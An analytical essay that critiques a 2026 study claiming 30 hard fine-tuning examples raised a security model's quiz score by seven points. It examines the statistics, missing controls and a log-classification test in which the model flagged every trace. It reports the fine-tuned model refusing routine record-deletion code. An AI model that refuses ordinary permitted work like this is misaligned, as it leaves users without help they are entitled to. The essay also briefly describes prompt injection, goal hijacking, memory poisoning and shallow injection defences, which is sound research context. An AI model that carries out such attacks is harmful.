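# Adversarial training examples in fine-tuning security language models: how much a few dozen hard cases can change

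## Small fine-tuning sets, hard examples and security models

A security-focused language model is a large language model trained further for work in computer security. It answers questions or labels data by continuing from a prompt, predicting one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The last stage of its training is usually fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some developers end that stage with a very small set of deliberately difficult examples and report a large gain. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) credited 30 such examples with a rise of about seven percentage points on a security quiz.

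Thirty examples is a very small set by the field's standards. It could plausibly work, but its effect could just as plausibly be limited to material much like the examples.

### The models and their jobs

Some security models answer questions, such as which programming weakness caused a reported vulnerability. Some classify scripts and logs as malicious or harmless. Others search source code for vulnerabilities. SecureFalcon (2023) does only this, for C code. Still others filter out attacks on another model before they reach it. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one such filter, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

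These jobs require quite different forms of output. A quiz question needs one letter out of four, a log classifier outputs a label, and an analyst's question needs a paragraph or two. A model can improve at one form without improving at another, even when the subject is the same.

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, a typical general-purpose security model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), and trained it on a further 5.1 billion tokens of security text filtered from four tebibytes of scraped files. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.0% at matching vulnerability reports to their root causes, and from 62.3% to 66.2% on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence.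 On two other security quizzes it stayed level or fell by about a point, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, it fell by 2.4 points. These quiz results are a useful comparison for a claim of seven points from 30 examples, although the tests and starting models differ.

That first version was a base model, which continued text but did not reliably follow instructions, so Kassianik and colleagues tested it mostly on multiple-choice questions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, then fine-tuned it into a chat model. Del Rosario began from a chat model of this family. Ordinary fine-tuning sets can be very large. For a later related model, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, used about two million examples and trained on them three times.

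In *CyberPal.AI*, Levi, Alluouche and colleagues (2024) at IBM fine-tuned existing chat models on about 400,000 security instructions, without first training them on large amounts of security text. Experts designed the templates and the rules for filling them from public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses, while a language model wrote many of the explanations and most of the later additions. Average scores rose by 17 to 24 points on the kinds of task that appeared in training and by 9 to 10 points, roughly half as much, on unfamiliar public security tests. According to the developers' own comparisons, IBM's successor models, described in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), improved mainly because of better data.

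### Fine-tuning step by step

An example in a fine-tuning set is a pair: a prompt, and the answer the developer wants. The model assigns a probability to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss measures how far these probabilities fall short of certainty. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition:

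loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Answers the model is already nearly certain to produce therefore add almost nothing, and hard examples affect the weights more than their number suggests.

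The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight so that the loss falls. It averages this direction over a batch of examples and then moves the weights a short distance along it. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate scales its size. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

Updating all eight billion weights takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 × r) and A (r × 4,096), multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. With the rank r set to 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA also stores W in 4-bit form, which saves more memory. Del Rosario used QLoRA at rank 16 on all the main matrices of each layer.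 With Llama's dimensions, that comes to about 42 million trainable numbers, which is only half a percent of the model but leaves ample room to memorise 30 short answers.

How much training a set of examples delivers depends on a simple product:

examples processed = steps × batch size

Del Rosario's first stage ran for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 8, so it processed 12,000 of the 80,851 examples, or 15% of an epoch. The last stage ran for 500 steps and processed 4,000 examples, counting repeats. If it used only the 30 new examples, as his description suggests, the model was trained on each one about 133 times.

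The count of 30 examples shows how much someone had to write, but not how much training changed the weights. CyberPal.AI was trained for two epochs on 400,000 instructions in batches of 2,048, which is roughly 390 steps. The 30-example stage took 500 steps, though each averaged over far fewer examples. A fair test of the 30 examples therefore needs a control model trained for the same 500 steps on ordinary data, to separate the effect of hard examples from the effect of more training.

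### What "adversarial" and "hard" refer to

Researchers use these words for at least three different things, and the differences matter for what a result means.

An attack input is something an attacker would give a system to get a result the system's owner forbids. Examples include jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, a model obeys an instruction hidden in a source such as a web page as if its user had written it.

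Developers can write hard examples about topics on which a model does badly. Del Rosario's 30 examples target the gaps that remained after two earlier rounds of training. Levi and colleagues automated this approach for test questions. For each question, they paired the right answer with every possible wrong one, asked a language model to choose between the two, and kept the wrong answers it was most likely to choose. Llama 3 8B scored 78.6% on the ordinary questions and 59.6% on the harder versions. Its CyberPal.AI version fell less, from 97.0% to 87.7%.

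Only testing the model shows whether it often fails an item, whatever the item's author intended. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, turned each simple fact, such as the country a village is in, into 21 differently worded sentences for the model to complete. They sampled ten completions of each sentence and scored the fact by the share of the 210 completions that were right.

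Adversarial examples, hard examples and security examples overlap, but they are not the same. An adversarial example isn't necessarily hard, since a model may catch a crude attack every time. The same model may always get the location of an obscure village wrong, though the question involves no adversary. Training a model to answer quiz questions about prompt injection also doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to prompt injection.

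### Why a small set might work

One hypothesis is that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Ye and colleagues found that 60 examples were enough to get good factual answers from four base models, and that 960 or more gave worse results. With a batch size of 16 and a single epoch, 60 examples take four training steps. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that 240 examples worked best and that models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

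Llama 3 8B scored lower in the 60-example runs when the examples were very hard. It averaged 45.2% after training on facts it had never got right, against 52.7% after training on facts it had got right between half and three quarters of the time. Whichever 60 examples it trained on, it correctly answered fewer than 3% of the test questions whose facts it had never produced before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped the model recall facts it had already stored but taught it almost no new ones. Weerawardhena and colleagues leave new security knowledge to the bulk training on text, because earlier research linked teaching facts in fine-tuning to more false statements.

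This may not carry over well to a security chat model, because Ye and colleagues started from base models that had never practised answering questions. A chat model has already had that practice, so much of the easy gain may be gone. Still, other evidence also suggests that existing abilities take less training to bring out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B picked up a behaviour it already tended towards when only 5% of the LoRA parameters could change, whereas new behaviours such as replying in Greek took at least 25%. That experiment varied the number of trainable parameters, not the number of examples, so it supports the idea only by analogy. If the hypothesis is right for security models, a small set should help across several question types on the same subject, and a good part of the gain should also appear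 in the matched control.

The examples may instead teach a form of answer. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on worked solutions to reasoning problems, keeping the number of training steps constant. For the model Olmo3-7B, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. They do not claim to know why, but two of their findings point towards form. The model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well for training as correct ones, and somewhat better on a test of graduate-level science (29.3% against 23.4%). The content of the solutions therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The smallest set in these experiments had 200 examples, several times the size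 of Del Rosario's, and the models were again base models.

*Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) reports a smaller result that is closer to the security case in model and method. Fine-tuning on about 150 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) at grading short answers from 0.68 to 0.73, but QLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B was less successful. A gain from learning the answer format should carry over to tests with the same format, such as other multiple-choice quizzes, and fade when the task is labelling a log.

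A small fine-tuning set might also, in effect, move a model's decision threshold. Suppose a model flags any log with a suspicion score above 0.5 and gives many real attacks a score of 0.45. If training raises every score by 0.1, the model will catch those attacks without getting better at telling them from harmless logs, and it will also flag the harmless logs that used to score 0.45.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first damaged the safety training of several chat models with 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then trained each model for ten epochs on a single refusal, which an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates, and measured the change in the share of malicious requests that got a harmful answer.

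| Model | Before the damage | After the damage | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One example can change a model's behaviour a great deal, at least when it restores something that earlier training had put there. *DataRx* (2026) offers the possible explanation that late training mostly shapes behaviour, and that a model whose refusals have weakened may still hold the knowledge behind them. But all three models also ended up giving fewer harmful answers than they had before the damage, so the example did more than repair them. Scores on general knowledge and ordinary tasks barely changed, which is only partly reassuring because those tests do not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look like attacks. If training has lowered the threshold for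 treating a request as an attack, detections and false alarms should both rise.

### Why the effect might be narrow

A model that sees each example 133 times will almost certainly memorise it. Kopiczko and colleagues found that 16 epochs were enough for near-perfect recall of the training answers, whether the set held 200 examples or 3,200. Memorisation alone does not prove that a gain is narrow, because Olmo3-7B kept its improvement on new problems long after it had memorised the training set. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost ground, with its average score falling from a peak of 29.1% after 8 epochs to 12.4% by 128. If a model has only memorised its training examples, its gain should disappear when the questions are reworded.

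Overlap between training and test questions makes memorisation look like skill. When Weerawardhena and colleagues checked public fine-tuning sets against common security tests, they found 79% to 91% of one test in a single set, depending on the matching method. The makers of that set had openly built it from the test's tasks. A set of 30 examples would be easier to check by hand, but when the same person writes the examples and the quiz, the two can share topics and phrasing even if no question appears in both.

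The other worry is that models learn surface cues, because fine-tuning rewards any feature that predicts the right label, even one unrelated to harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined chat models with two published defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. They joined two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question in 6% of cases and the second in 90%. Without StruQ, it refused the second in 4%. Attacks in the defence's training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the model had learned to reject text in that position. Inserting one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%.

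These were full defence pipelines, and a few dozen examples give a model even less help in distinguishing an attack from its incidental wording. One person writing 30 examples in an afternoon will repeat favourite phrases and probably put the dangerous part in the same place each time. A model that relies on such cues will probably miss a disguised attack and flag a harmless script that contains a word it associates with attacks.

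## Thirty added examples and a seven-point gain on a security quiz

Del Rosario published his study in January 2026. He wanted a model that could read the activity logs of AI agents (models that act through software tools) and notice attacks spread over several steps, each of which can look harmless by itself. Working independently, he fine-tuned Cisco's chat model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, in three rounds and called the resulting models V2, V3 and V4. He trained them on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory.

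### The corpus and the three rounds

The first round drew on 80,851 examples, of which 45,825 came from 18 existing datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, generated the other 35,026 from templates, as invented agent logs in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does and when. Del Rosario describes the 18 datasets as cybersecurity sources, but the largest, HelpSteer, is a general dataset about the helpfulness of answers. HelpSteer and three other sets on answer quality and factual accuracy supply 42% of the examples from existing datasets. The prompt-injection set has 526 examples and the jailbreak set has 79.

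Del Rosario deliberately stopped training V2 after 1,500 steps, with most of the corpus unused, and credits the early stop with preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. V2's loss still fell by 86%. Memorising individual answers can't explain that drop, because V2 had not trained on any example twice. It had probably learned what the examples have in common, which may be a great deal because 43% of the corpus is templated logs.

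For V3 he halved the learning rate, added 111 examples and trained for 500 more steps. He based the examples on two public lists of threats to AI agents: the 2026 Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, and Microsoft's taxonomy of the ways agents fail. They cover attacks such as goal hijacking, where an attacker replaces the agent's task with another, and memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information in the agent's stored notes to mislead it later.

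V4 added the 30 "adversarial" examples and another 500 steps. These are items written against known weaknesses, not attack inputs, and Del Rosario lists four kinds of content:

- definitions of attack success rate and other security metrics
- the distinction between content safety (whether a model's text is harmful) and behavioural security (whether an agent's actions are)
- the analysis of attack chains with several steps
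- further items aimed at whatever gaps remained

He lists the 30 examples as a separate file, agentic_security_augmentation_v4.jsonl, and also released the quiz. Anyone can therefore compare the examples with the 70 test questions, which most such studies don't allow.

### Five more right answers

Del Rosario wrote the quiz himself. It has 70 multiple-choice questions, 20 on the security of agents and 50 on traditional security. One sample question shows a short log in which an agent asks for a user's documents folder, reads 2.3 MB of files and then uploads 2.3 MB to an outside website. The model has to choose among harmless activity, data theft, a policy violation and a hallucination.

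He reports the scores as percentages. With so few questions, it is easier to see what happened by counting right answers.

| Model | Score | Correct of 70 | Agent security, of 20 | Traditional security, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.9% | 30 | not given | not given |
| V2 | 61.4% | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| V3 | 67.1% | 47 | 13 | 34 |
| V4 | 74.3% | 52 | 14 | 38 |

Each question is worth 1.4 points, so the seven-point gain is five questions. That is a net figure, so V4 may have corrected more than five of V3's wrong answers and missed some questions that V3 got right.

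Three of V3's four extra right answers were on agent questions, roughly as one would expect, since its added examples were about agents. V4's added examples covered metrics for attacks on models, behavioural security and attack chains, which sound mostly like agent security, yet V4 gained only one agent question and four traditional ones. The examples may have helped with a neighbouring subject. Or their content may have mattered little and the extra training more, since there were more traditional questions left to gain (16, against 7 about agents). The counts are too small to tell which explanation is right.

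Del Rosario also compares written answers, where the improvement looks much larger. He counts errors in categories such as unsafe code and missing human oversight, and the total falls from 141 for V2 to 35 for V3 and 7 for V4. Most of that drop came with V3, before the 30 examples were added. The errors must come from a different set of prompts than the quiz, because V2 got only 27 quiz questions wrong and a single category has 47 errors.

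He quotes three of these prompts. In each case V2 wrote the requested code, V4 refused, and he marked the refusal as correct. One prompt asked for a network scan with automatic patching and another for code to extract access keys from configuration files. Some caution is easy to defend in both cases. The third asked for code to delete database records older than 30 days, which is routine maintenance. V4 replied that it could not provide the code without human oversight, and listed safeguards such as approval and a verified backup. Most administrators would rather have had the code along with the safeguards. Some of the fall in errors may therefore come from V4 refusing more readily, as it would with a lower decision threshold.

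### What the significance test compared

The study's significance test compares the untuned model with V4. It therefore covers all three rounds, including V2's 12,000 ordinary examples, and cannot isolate the effect of the last 30.

The test is McNemar's, which looks only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Del Rosario reports a statistic of 18.05 and p < 0.001. With the usual correction for small samples, the formula is:

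statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that went from wrong to right, and c is the number that went from right to wrong. If 20 answers improved and none got worse, the statistic would be 19²/20, which is exactly 18.05. But the scores rose from 30 to 52, a net gain of 22. No values of b and c that differ by 22 produce 18.05, with or without the correction, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

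It does not affect the conclusion that the three rounds together raised the score on this quiz by more than chance could plausibly explain. Even if as many answers as possible got worse, so that 40 improved and 18 worsened, the p-value would still be below 0.01.

The 30 examples need a comparison between V3 and V4. If five answers improved and none got worse, the exact test treats them like five coin flips that all came up heads, and counts five tails as equally surprising:

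p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This p-value narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it assumes the best case, in which no answers got worse. One more improved answer would have lowered it to 0.031. If six answers improved and one got worse, p is 0.125, and if seven improved and two got worse, it is 0.18.

Some answers probably got worse, because retraining tends to change individual answers even when the overall score barely changes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the same model five times on each of 13 language tasks, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly varied, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same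 meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4%, close to V3's score on the security quiz, and two runs disagreed on 21% of the items.

If answers changed at the rate seen on WiC, about 15 of Del Rosario's 70 would change. A net gain of five would then mean that ten answers improved and five got worse, with a p-value of 0.30. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, and retrained it from the same starting point each time. V4 continued from V3 and presumably kept more of V3's answers. Still, it is generous to assume that no answers got worse.

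The evidence is stronger for the two later rounds combined. From V2 to V4 the score rose by nine questions, which gives p = 0.004 if no answers got worse and p below 0.05 if at most four did. So V3 and V4 together probably improved the score. The chosen examples may not have been responsible, though, because those rounds also gave the model 1,000 more steps of training.

### How much training each round delivered

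Del Rosario concludes that 141 targeted examples, the 111 and the 30 together, can be "more effective than indiscriminate scaling". Counting the examples someone had to collect or write, V2 gained one question for every 6,200 in its corpus, and V4 gained one for every six.

The table below instead shows the number of presentations, which counts an example each time the model processes it. The pass figures are based on the assumption that V3 and V4 trained only on their new examples.

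| Round | New examples | Presentations | Passes over the new examples | Questions gained | Gain per 1,000 presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 80,851 | 12,000 | 0.15 | 13 | 1.1 |
| V3 | 111 | 4,000 | 36 | 4 | 1.0 |
| V4 | 30 | 4,000 | 133 | 5 | 1.3 |

The score rose by about one question per thousand presentations in each round, and V3 and V4 differ by a single question. Although the 141 targeted examples made up less than 0.2% of the data, they accounted for 40% of the training.

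The claim about scaling also has a simpler problem. V2's training stopped after 15% of its corpus, leaving 68,851 examples unused, so the study didn't test what training on more data would have done. Del Rosario compared 12,000 presentations of varied material with 8,000 further presentations of a narrow selection, given afterwards to a model that had already improved.

Two points favor his reading. Gains usually shrink as training goes on, and the later rounds used half the learning rate, so improving at the same pace was perhaps harder than it looks. And if the corpus is as repetitive as the early fall in loss suggests, its unused 85% might have added little. Both guesses are reasonable, but 500 more steps on the old data would have tested them.

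Repetition might also explain the gain. Kopiczko and colleagues did not select their small training sets for difficulty, yet repeating them still improved results. In one comparison, they trained Olmo3-7B on solutions to mathematics problems for 6,400 updates, not far from the 4,000 presentations in Del Rosario's last round. The model averaged 10.6% on three hard reasoning tests after one pass over 6,400 solutions, and 24.5% after 32 passes over 200. It scored slightly higher, at 26.1%, after 16 passes over 400, so the benefit of repetition has a limit.

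If repetition can do that, then 30 ordinary examples shown 133 times might also have raised the quiz score, though the comparison with long worked solutions is loose. In the same experiments, the model lost less general knowledge from many passes over 200 examples than from one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

All of this assumes that the last round used only the 30 new examples, which Del Rosario's accounting leaves in some doubt. The 45,825 collected and 35,026 generated examples add up to 80,851. In his appendix, he adds the 141 later examples to reach 80,992, then gives 80,851 as the total after removing duplicates. Both totals can be right only if he removed exactly 141 duplicates, the same number he had added. A bookkeeping error seems more likely, but the merged total means that V3 and V4 may have been trained on old and new data together.

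In that case, drawing 4,000 presentations from a pool of about 81,000 would give each example a 5% chance of appearing. Training would have included only one or two of the 30 adversarial examples, once each, and nearly all of V4's improvement would have come from ordinary data.

### The missing controls

The obvious training data for a matched control is the part of the original corpus that V2 never reached. If a copy of V3 trained on that data instead also answered about five more questions correctly, there would be no reason to attribute the gain to the 30 examples in particular.

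That control doesn't test the effect of repetition, because the old data would appear only once. So a third model should train on 30 other examples, again for 500 steps. Ideally, the same author would write them in the same style but about things V3 already knows, so that the two small sets differ in little besides difficulty. Drawing examples at random from the corpus would be simpler, but many of those are logs or general chat and look nothing like the new material.

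The chosen set would not necessarily beat a random set of the same size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) selected 15,607 of their 59,107 training examples using a score for reasoning quality, and found that these worked no better than the same number drawn at random.

Their project, which taught models to reason in Greek, also shows why each of these models would need several training runs. Their best fine-tuned model scored slightly below the untuned one, and for several weeks they blamed the data and built five more training sets. Then they retrained one LoRA configuration, changing only the seed. On 1,000 test questions, the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and larger than V4's gain over V3.

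Part of that gap came from formatting, as the weakest run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The models were also several times larger than Del Rosario's, and three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. But with only one run each of V3 and V4, the spread can't be estimated at all, and V3 may have scored unusually low or V4 unusually high by chance.

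Large effects can still be detected despite this kind of noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same general instructions with different seeds, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on a harmfulness test. Every fine-tuned model in the experiment was still substantially more harmful than the one it started from. The 22-question difference between V4 and the untuned model is probably also too large to be noise, but a five-question difference is much more likely to be.

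Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference reliably. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 7.1-point gain would take about eight runs of each version. The standard deviation could well be larger on a 70-question quiz, where each changed answer moves the score further, so more than eight may be needed.

Del Rosario lists single runs and small test sets among the study's limitations and proposes training with more than three seeds as future work.

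### Whether the quiz guided the examples

Del Rosario describes the 30 examples as aimed at the knowledge gaps that remained after V3, and he found such gaps mainly through the quiz. V3 got 23 quiz questions wrong, so 30 examples were enough to address every one.

If he wrote the examples with those mistakes in mind, the quiz was no longer an independent test, even if he copied none of its questions. Suppose V3 missed a question about what attack success rate means, and the new file includes an example that defines it. After 133 passes, the model will have learned the definition and will answer correctly. The definition is true and perhaps useful, but the extra mark isn't evidence that the model learned any of the thousands of other facts the quiz was supposed to sample.

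That would also fit Ye and colleagues' finding that their 60-example sets taught models almost nothing about facts outside the training data. The model would improve on the definitions in the file but not on closely related ones.

Del Rosario writes that he checked carefully for leakage between training and test data. He also concedes that he developed the quiz without independent validation, and that this could inflate his results. His published code for removing duplicates from the training data compares only the first 200 characters of each instruction, after converting them to lower case. This check would miss a quiz question whose first line had been reworded.

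*RedSage* (2026), a report on another security model with eight billion weights, describes a stricter method. The developers compared generated training items with their test questions by meaning and removed any whose similarity score was above 0.9. They found some to remove even though separate processes had produced the two sets in different formats. But this filter only removes items that closely resemble a test question, so it might keep a training item that explains attack success rate even if the test has a question about it.

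The better remedy is a quiz written by someone else who hasn't seen the 30 examples. Failing that, Del Rosario could have split his own questions in two before V3, used one half to look for gaps and reported scores only on the other. But each half would have had only 35 questions, an even smaller sample.

### A test from outside

He also ran one test that he hadn't written, the 100 multiple-choice questions on computer security in MMLU. V4 scored 74%. He gives no score for the untuned model, so one can't tell from his figures alone whether fine-tuning helped.

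Other developers have measured it. The untuned model scored 76% on the same subject in the tests for *RedSage*, and 77% in Cisco's own, averaged over five trials. V4 also had some help that the untuned model lacked in the first of these comparisons, namely five solved questions in its prompt. (Del Rosario's appendix on compressing the model mentions MMLU scores of 78% before and 76% after, without specifying the subject. Even 78% would be a gain of only one or two questions.)

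Scores from different laboratories are not always comparable. DeepHat, another security model, scored 62% on a threat-intelligence quiz in the tests for *RedSage* but 49% on the same quiz in Cisco's tests, where it lost many marks for not putting its answer on the last line as instructed. However, the two laboratories' MMLU scores for the model Del Rosario started from are within a point of each other, so a baseline of 76% or 77% seems fairly reliable.

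Three rounds of training added 22 right answers on his own 70-question quiz, but apparently none on the 100 MMLU questions. The untuned model had less room to improve on MMLU, and those questions date from 2021 and earlier, before many people worried about hijacked agents, so they reveal little about agent security. They are relevant to the quiz's 50 traditional questions, where V4 made four of its five gains over V3. If those four gains had come from a broader grasp of computer security, the MMLU score might have risen at least slightly too.

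### The case for the method

Del Rosario reports that the last round took only about 30 minutes of training on a machine that fits on a desk. Writing 30 examples takes perhaps a day for someone who knows the subject. A developer who can name 30 specific things a model should know, and only needs it to learn those, doesn't have to show that the training transfers to other questions, because memorised definitions are still correct.

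Checking what a model gets wrong before choosing its training data is better than adding whatever data is available, and V3's gains on agent questions after training on agent threats are consistent with this. But five questions from one run on a home-made quiz are weak evidence for the stronger claim that a few well-chosen examples improve a model's security knowledge more than thousands of ordinary ones. A separate trial on agent logs, which produced many false alarms, gives further reason to doubt that claim.

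He released the data, the training scripts and the quiz, so somebody else can run the missing comparisons. These would involve three versions of the last round, one with the 30 hard examples, one with 30 easy examples in the same style, and one with fresh material from the old corpus. With eight seeds per version and half an hour per run, the 24 runs would take twelve hours on the same desktop machine.

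## The same model asked to classify agent activity logs

Del Rosario built his model to find attacks in the activity logs of AI agents, a skill the quiz tested only indirectly. He also tested it directly by having V4 classify 30 logs, 15 of attacks and 15 of ordinary work. V4 did not call any of them benign.

### What a trace looks like

The logs are modelled on OpenTelemetry traces. A trace, as OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes it, records the path of one request through a system. It consists of spans, one for each piece of work, and each span has a name, a start and end time, a status and the ID of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for what agents do, such as invoke_agent for a run of the agent and execute_tool for the use of a tool. An agent that prepares a weekly sales report might leave this trace:

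| Span | Operation | Started by | Start | End | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent: report-agent | – | 0.0 s | 6.2 s | Unset |
| 2 | execute_tool: query_database | 1 | 0.3 s | 1.9 s | Unset |
| 3 | execute_tool: generate_pdf | 1 | 2.1 s | 4.8 s | Unset |
| 4 | execute_tool: email_report | 1 | 5.0 s | 6.1 s | Unset |

"Unset" is the default status and means that the step finished without an error, whether or not it was permitted. If the agent had emailed the report to a competitor, the table above would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, one needs the recipient's address and some idea of who may see the sales figures. The conventions also make it optional to record the agent's instructions and messages, so a trace may not show what the user asked for. Del Rosario prints two sample traces, which are simpler still. Each line gives a time, an agent, an action and a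 status, plus an address or file path where there is one.

A quiz question on the same subject is easier in some ways, because it usually contains a problem for the model to name. With a trace, the model first has to decide whether there is a problem, and in most companies there almost never is. A model could learn the definition of every attack on the OWASP list without learning what an ordinary nightly backup looks like.

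### The 30 traces recounted

V4 could label each trace benign, suspicious or malicious. Del Rosario reports 30% accuracy, with 60% of the malicious traces and 66.7% of the benign ones called malicious. In counts:

| True label | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (15) | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Benign (15) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Only nine of V4's 30 answers were right. No trace had "suspicious" as its true label, so all 11 of V4's "suspicious" answers counted as wrong. That seems harsh for the six traces that were attacks, since an analyst would have wanted to look at those. But if "suspicious" counts as an alarm, V4 flagged all 30 traces, as would a program that always printed "malicious".

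*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a pair of rates that makes this easy to see:

missed-attack rate = attacks let through ÷ all attacks

benign pass rate = harmless inputs let through ÷ all harmless inputs

A good filter lets through few attacks and most harmless traces. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, V4 let through no traces of either kind. If only "malicious" counts, it let through 40% of the attacks and 33% of the harmless traces, so it passed attacks slightly more often than harmless traces.

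That difference comes from a single trace and means little, but the labels show no sign that V4 could separate the two groups. Of the 225 possible pairs of one malicious and one benign trace, V4 gave the malicious trace the more serious label in 45, the less serious label in 60, and the same label as the benign trace in 120.

With only 15 benign traces, the share V4 called malicious is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88%. V4 cleared none of them, which is firmer evidence. If it normally cleared half of all benign traces, the chance of clearing none of 15 would be one in 32,768.

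Del Rosario rules out automatic blocking and recommends the model for monitoring and alerts, with a person checking its output. Even that seems optimistic. If ten traces in a thousand were attacks, then at his measured rates V4 would label six of them malicious, along with 660 harmless traces. An analyst checking those alerts would find attacks about as often as one opening traces at random. In the test, V4 labelled one harmless trace privilege escalation, an attack in which someone gains access rights they should not have. The trace showed an agent copying code, running its tests, building the program and installing it on a staging server, which software teams do many times a day.

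For this test he used a compressed copy of V4 that stores each weight in about 4 bits, whereas his published quiz command loads the 16-bit version. By his figures, compression lowers the MMLU score by about two points, which is probably too little to explain a failure this complete. He did not run the 16-bit version on the traces.

### A second prompt that changed nothing

Del Rosario then tried the same 30 traces with a longer prompt. In it, he explained that most business workflows are benign, listed signs of harmless and malicious activity, and gave two worked examples: an agent emailing a report to a manager, and an agent sending a password file to an attacker's server. Every reported figure stayed the same, and he concludes that the result "definitively rules out prompt-based solutions".

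The result rules out this prompt as a fix, but not as a small improvement. If the prompt let V4 clear one harmless trace in ten, V4 would still have about a 21% chance of clearing none of 15. The prompt also had weaknesses that another might avoid.

In each worked example, the user's message includes an analysis that names the correct label, and the sample reply repeats it. A model can follow that pattern by copying the label, but the trace it then has to classify comes without one. The prompt also kept "suspicious" as an option, though it could never be correct, and ended with a request for "any attack patterns". A fairer test would offer two labels and show the answers to the worked examples only in the replies.

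Del Rosario could also have checked the probabilities V4 assigned to each label. Suppose V4 gave "benign" a probability of 0.3 on most harmless traces and 0.05 on most attacks. It would never choose that label, but a threshold of 0.15 would separate the two groups fairly well without retraining. If the probabilities were the same for both groups, his pessimism about prompting would have much better support.

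Other work measures the effect of the prompt separately for each model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* treats each pairing of model and system prompt as a separate classifier, with its own missed-attack and benign pass rates. *ZeroFalse* (2025) compared two prompts on the related task of separating a code scanner's false alarms from real vulnerabilities. The longer prompt added the full path of the data through the program, guidance for the type of weakness and a checklist. A few models, including DeepSeek-R1, did slightly worse with it. A null result from one prompt and one model is therefore weak evidence about prompting in general.

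### Whether attack-heavy data caused the failure

Del Rosario blames the training data. He estimates that 90% of it concerned attacks, and argues that with so few examples of ordinary work, the model learned to treat any sequence of several actions as a threat. This is plausible, because if nearly all the logs in training show attacks, the log format becomes a surface cue for "malicious".

The 90% estimate can't be right for the whole corpus, however. HelpSteer and the three similar general sets make up 24% of it and aren't about attacks, so at most 76% of the corpus could be. The estimate may hold for the agent logs, which are what matter here, but he doesn't report how many of them are benign and how many are malicious.

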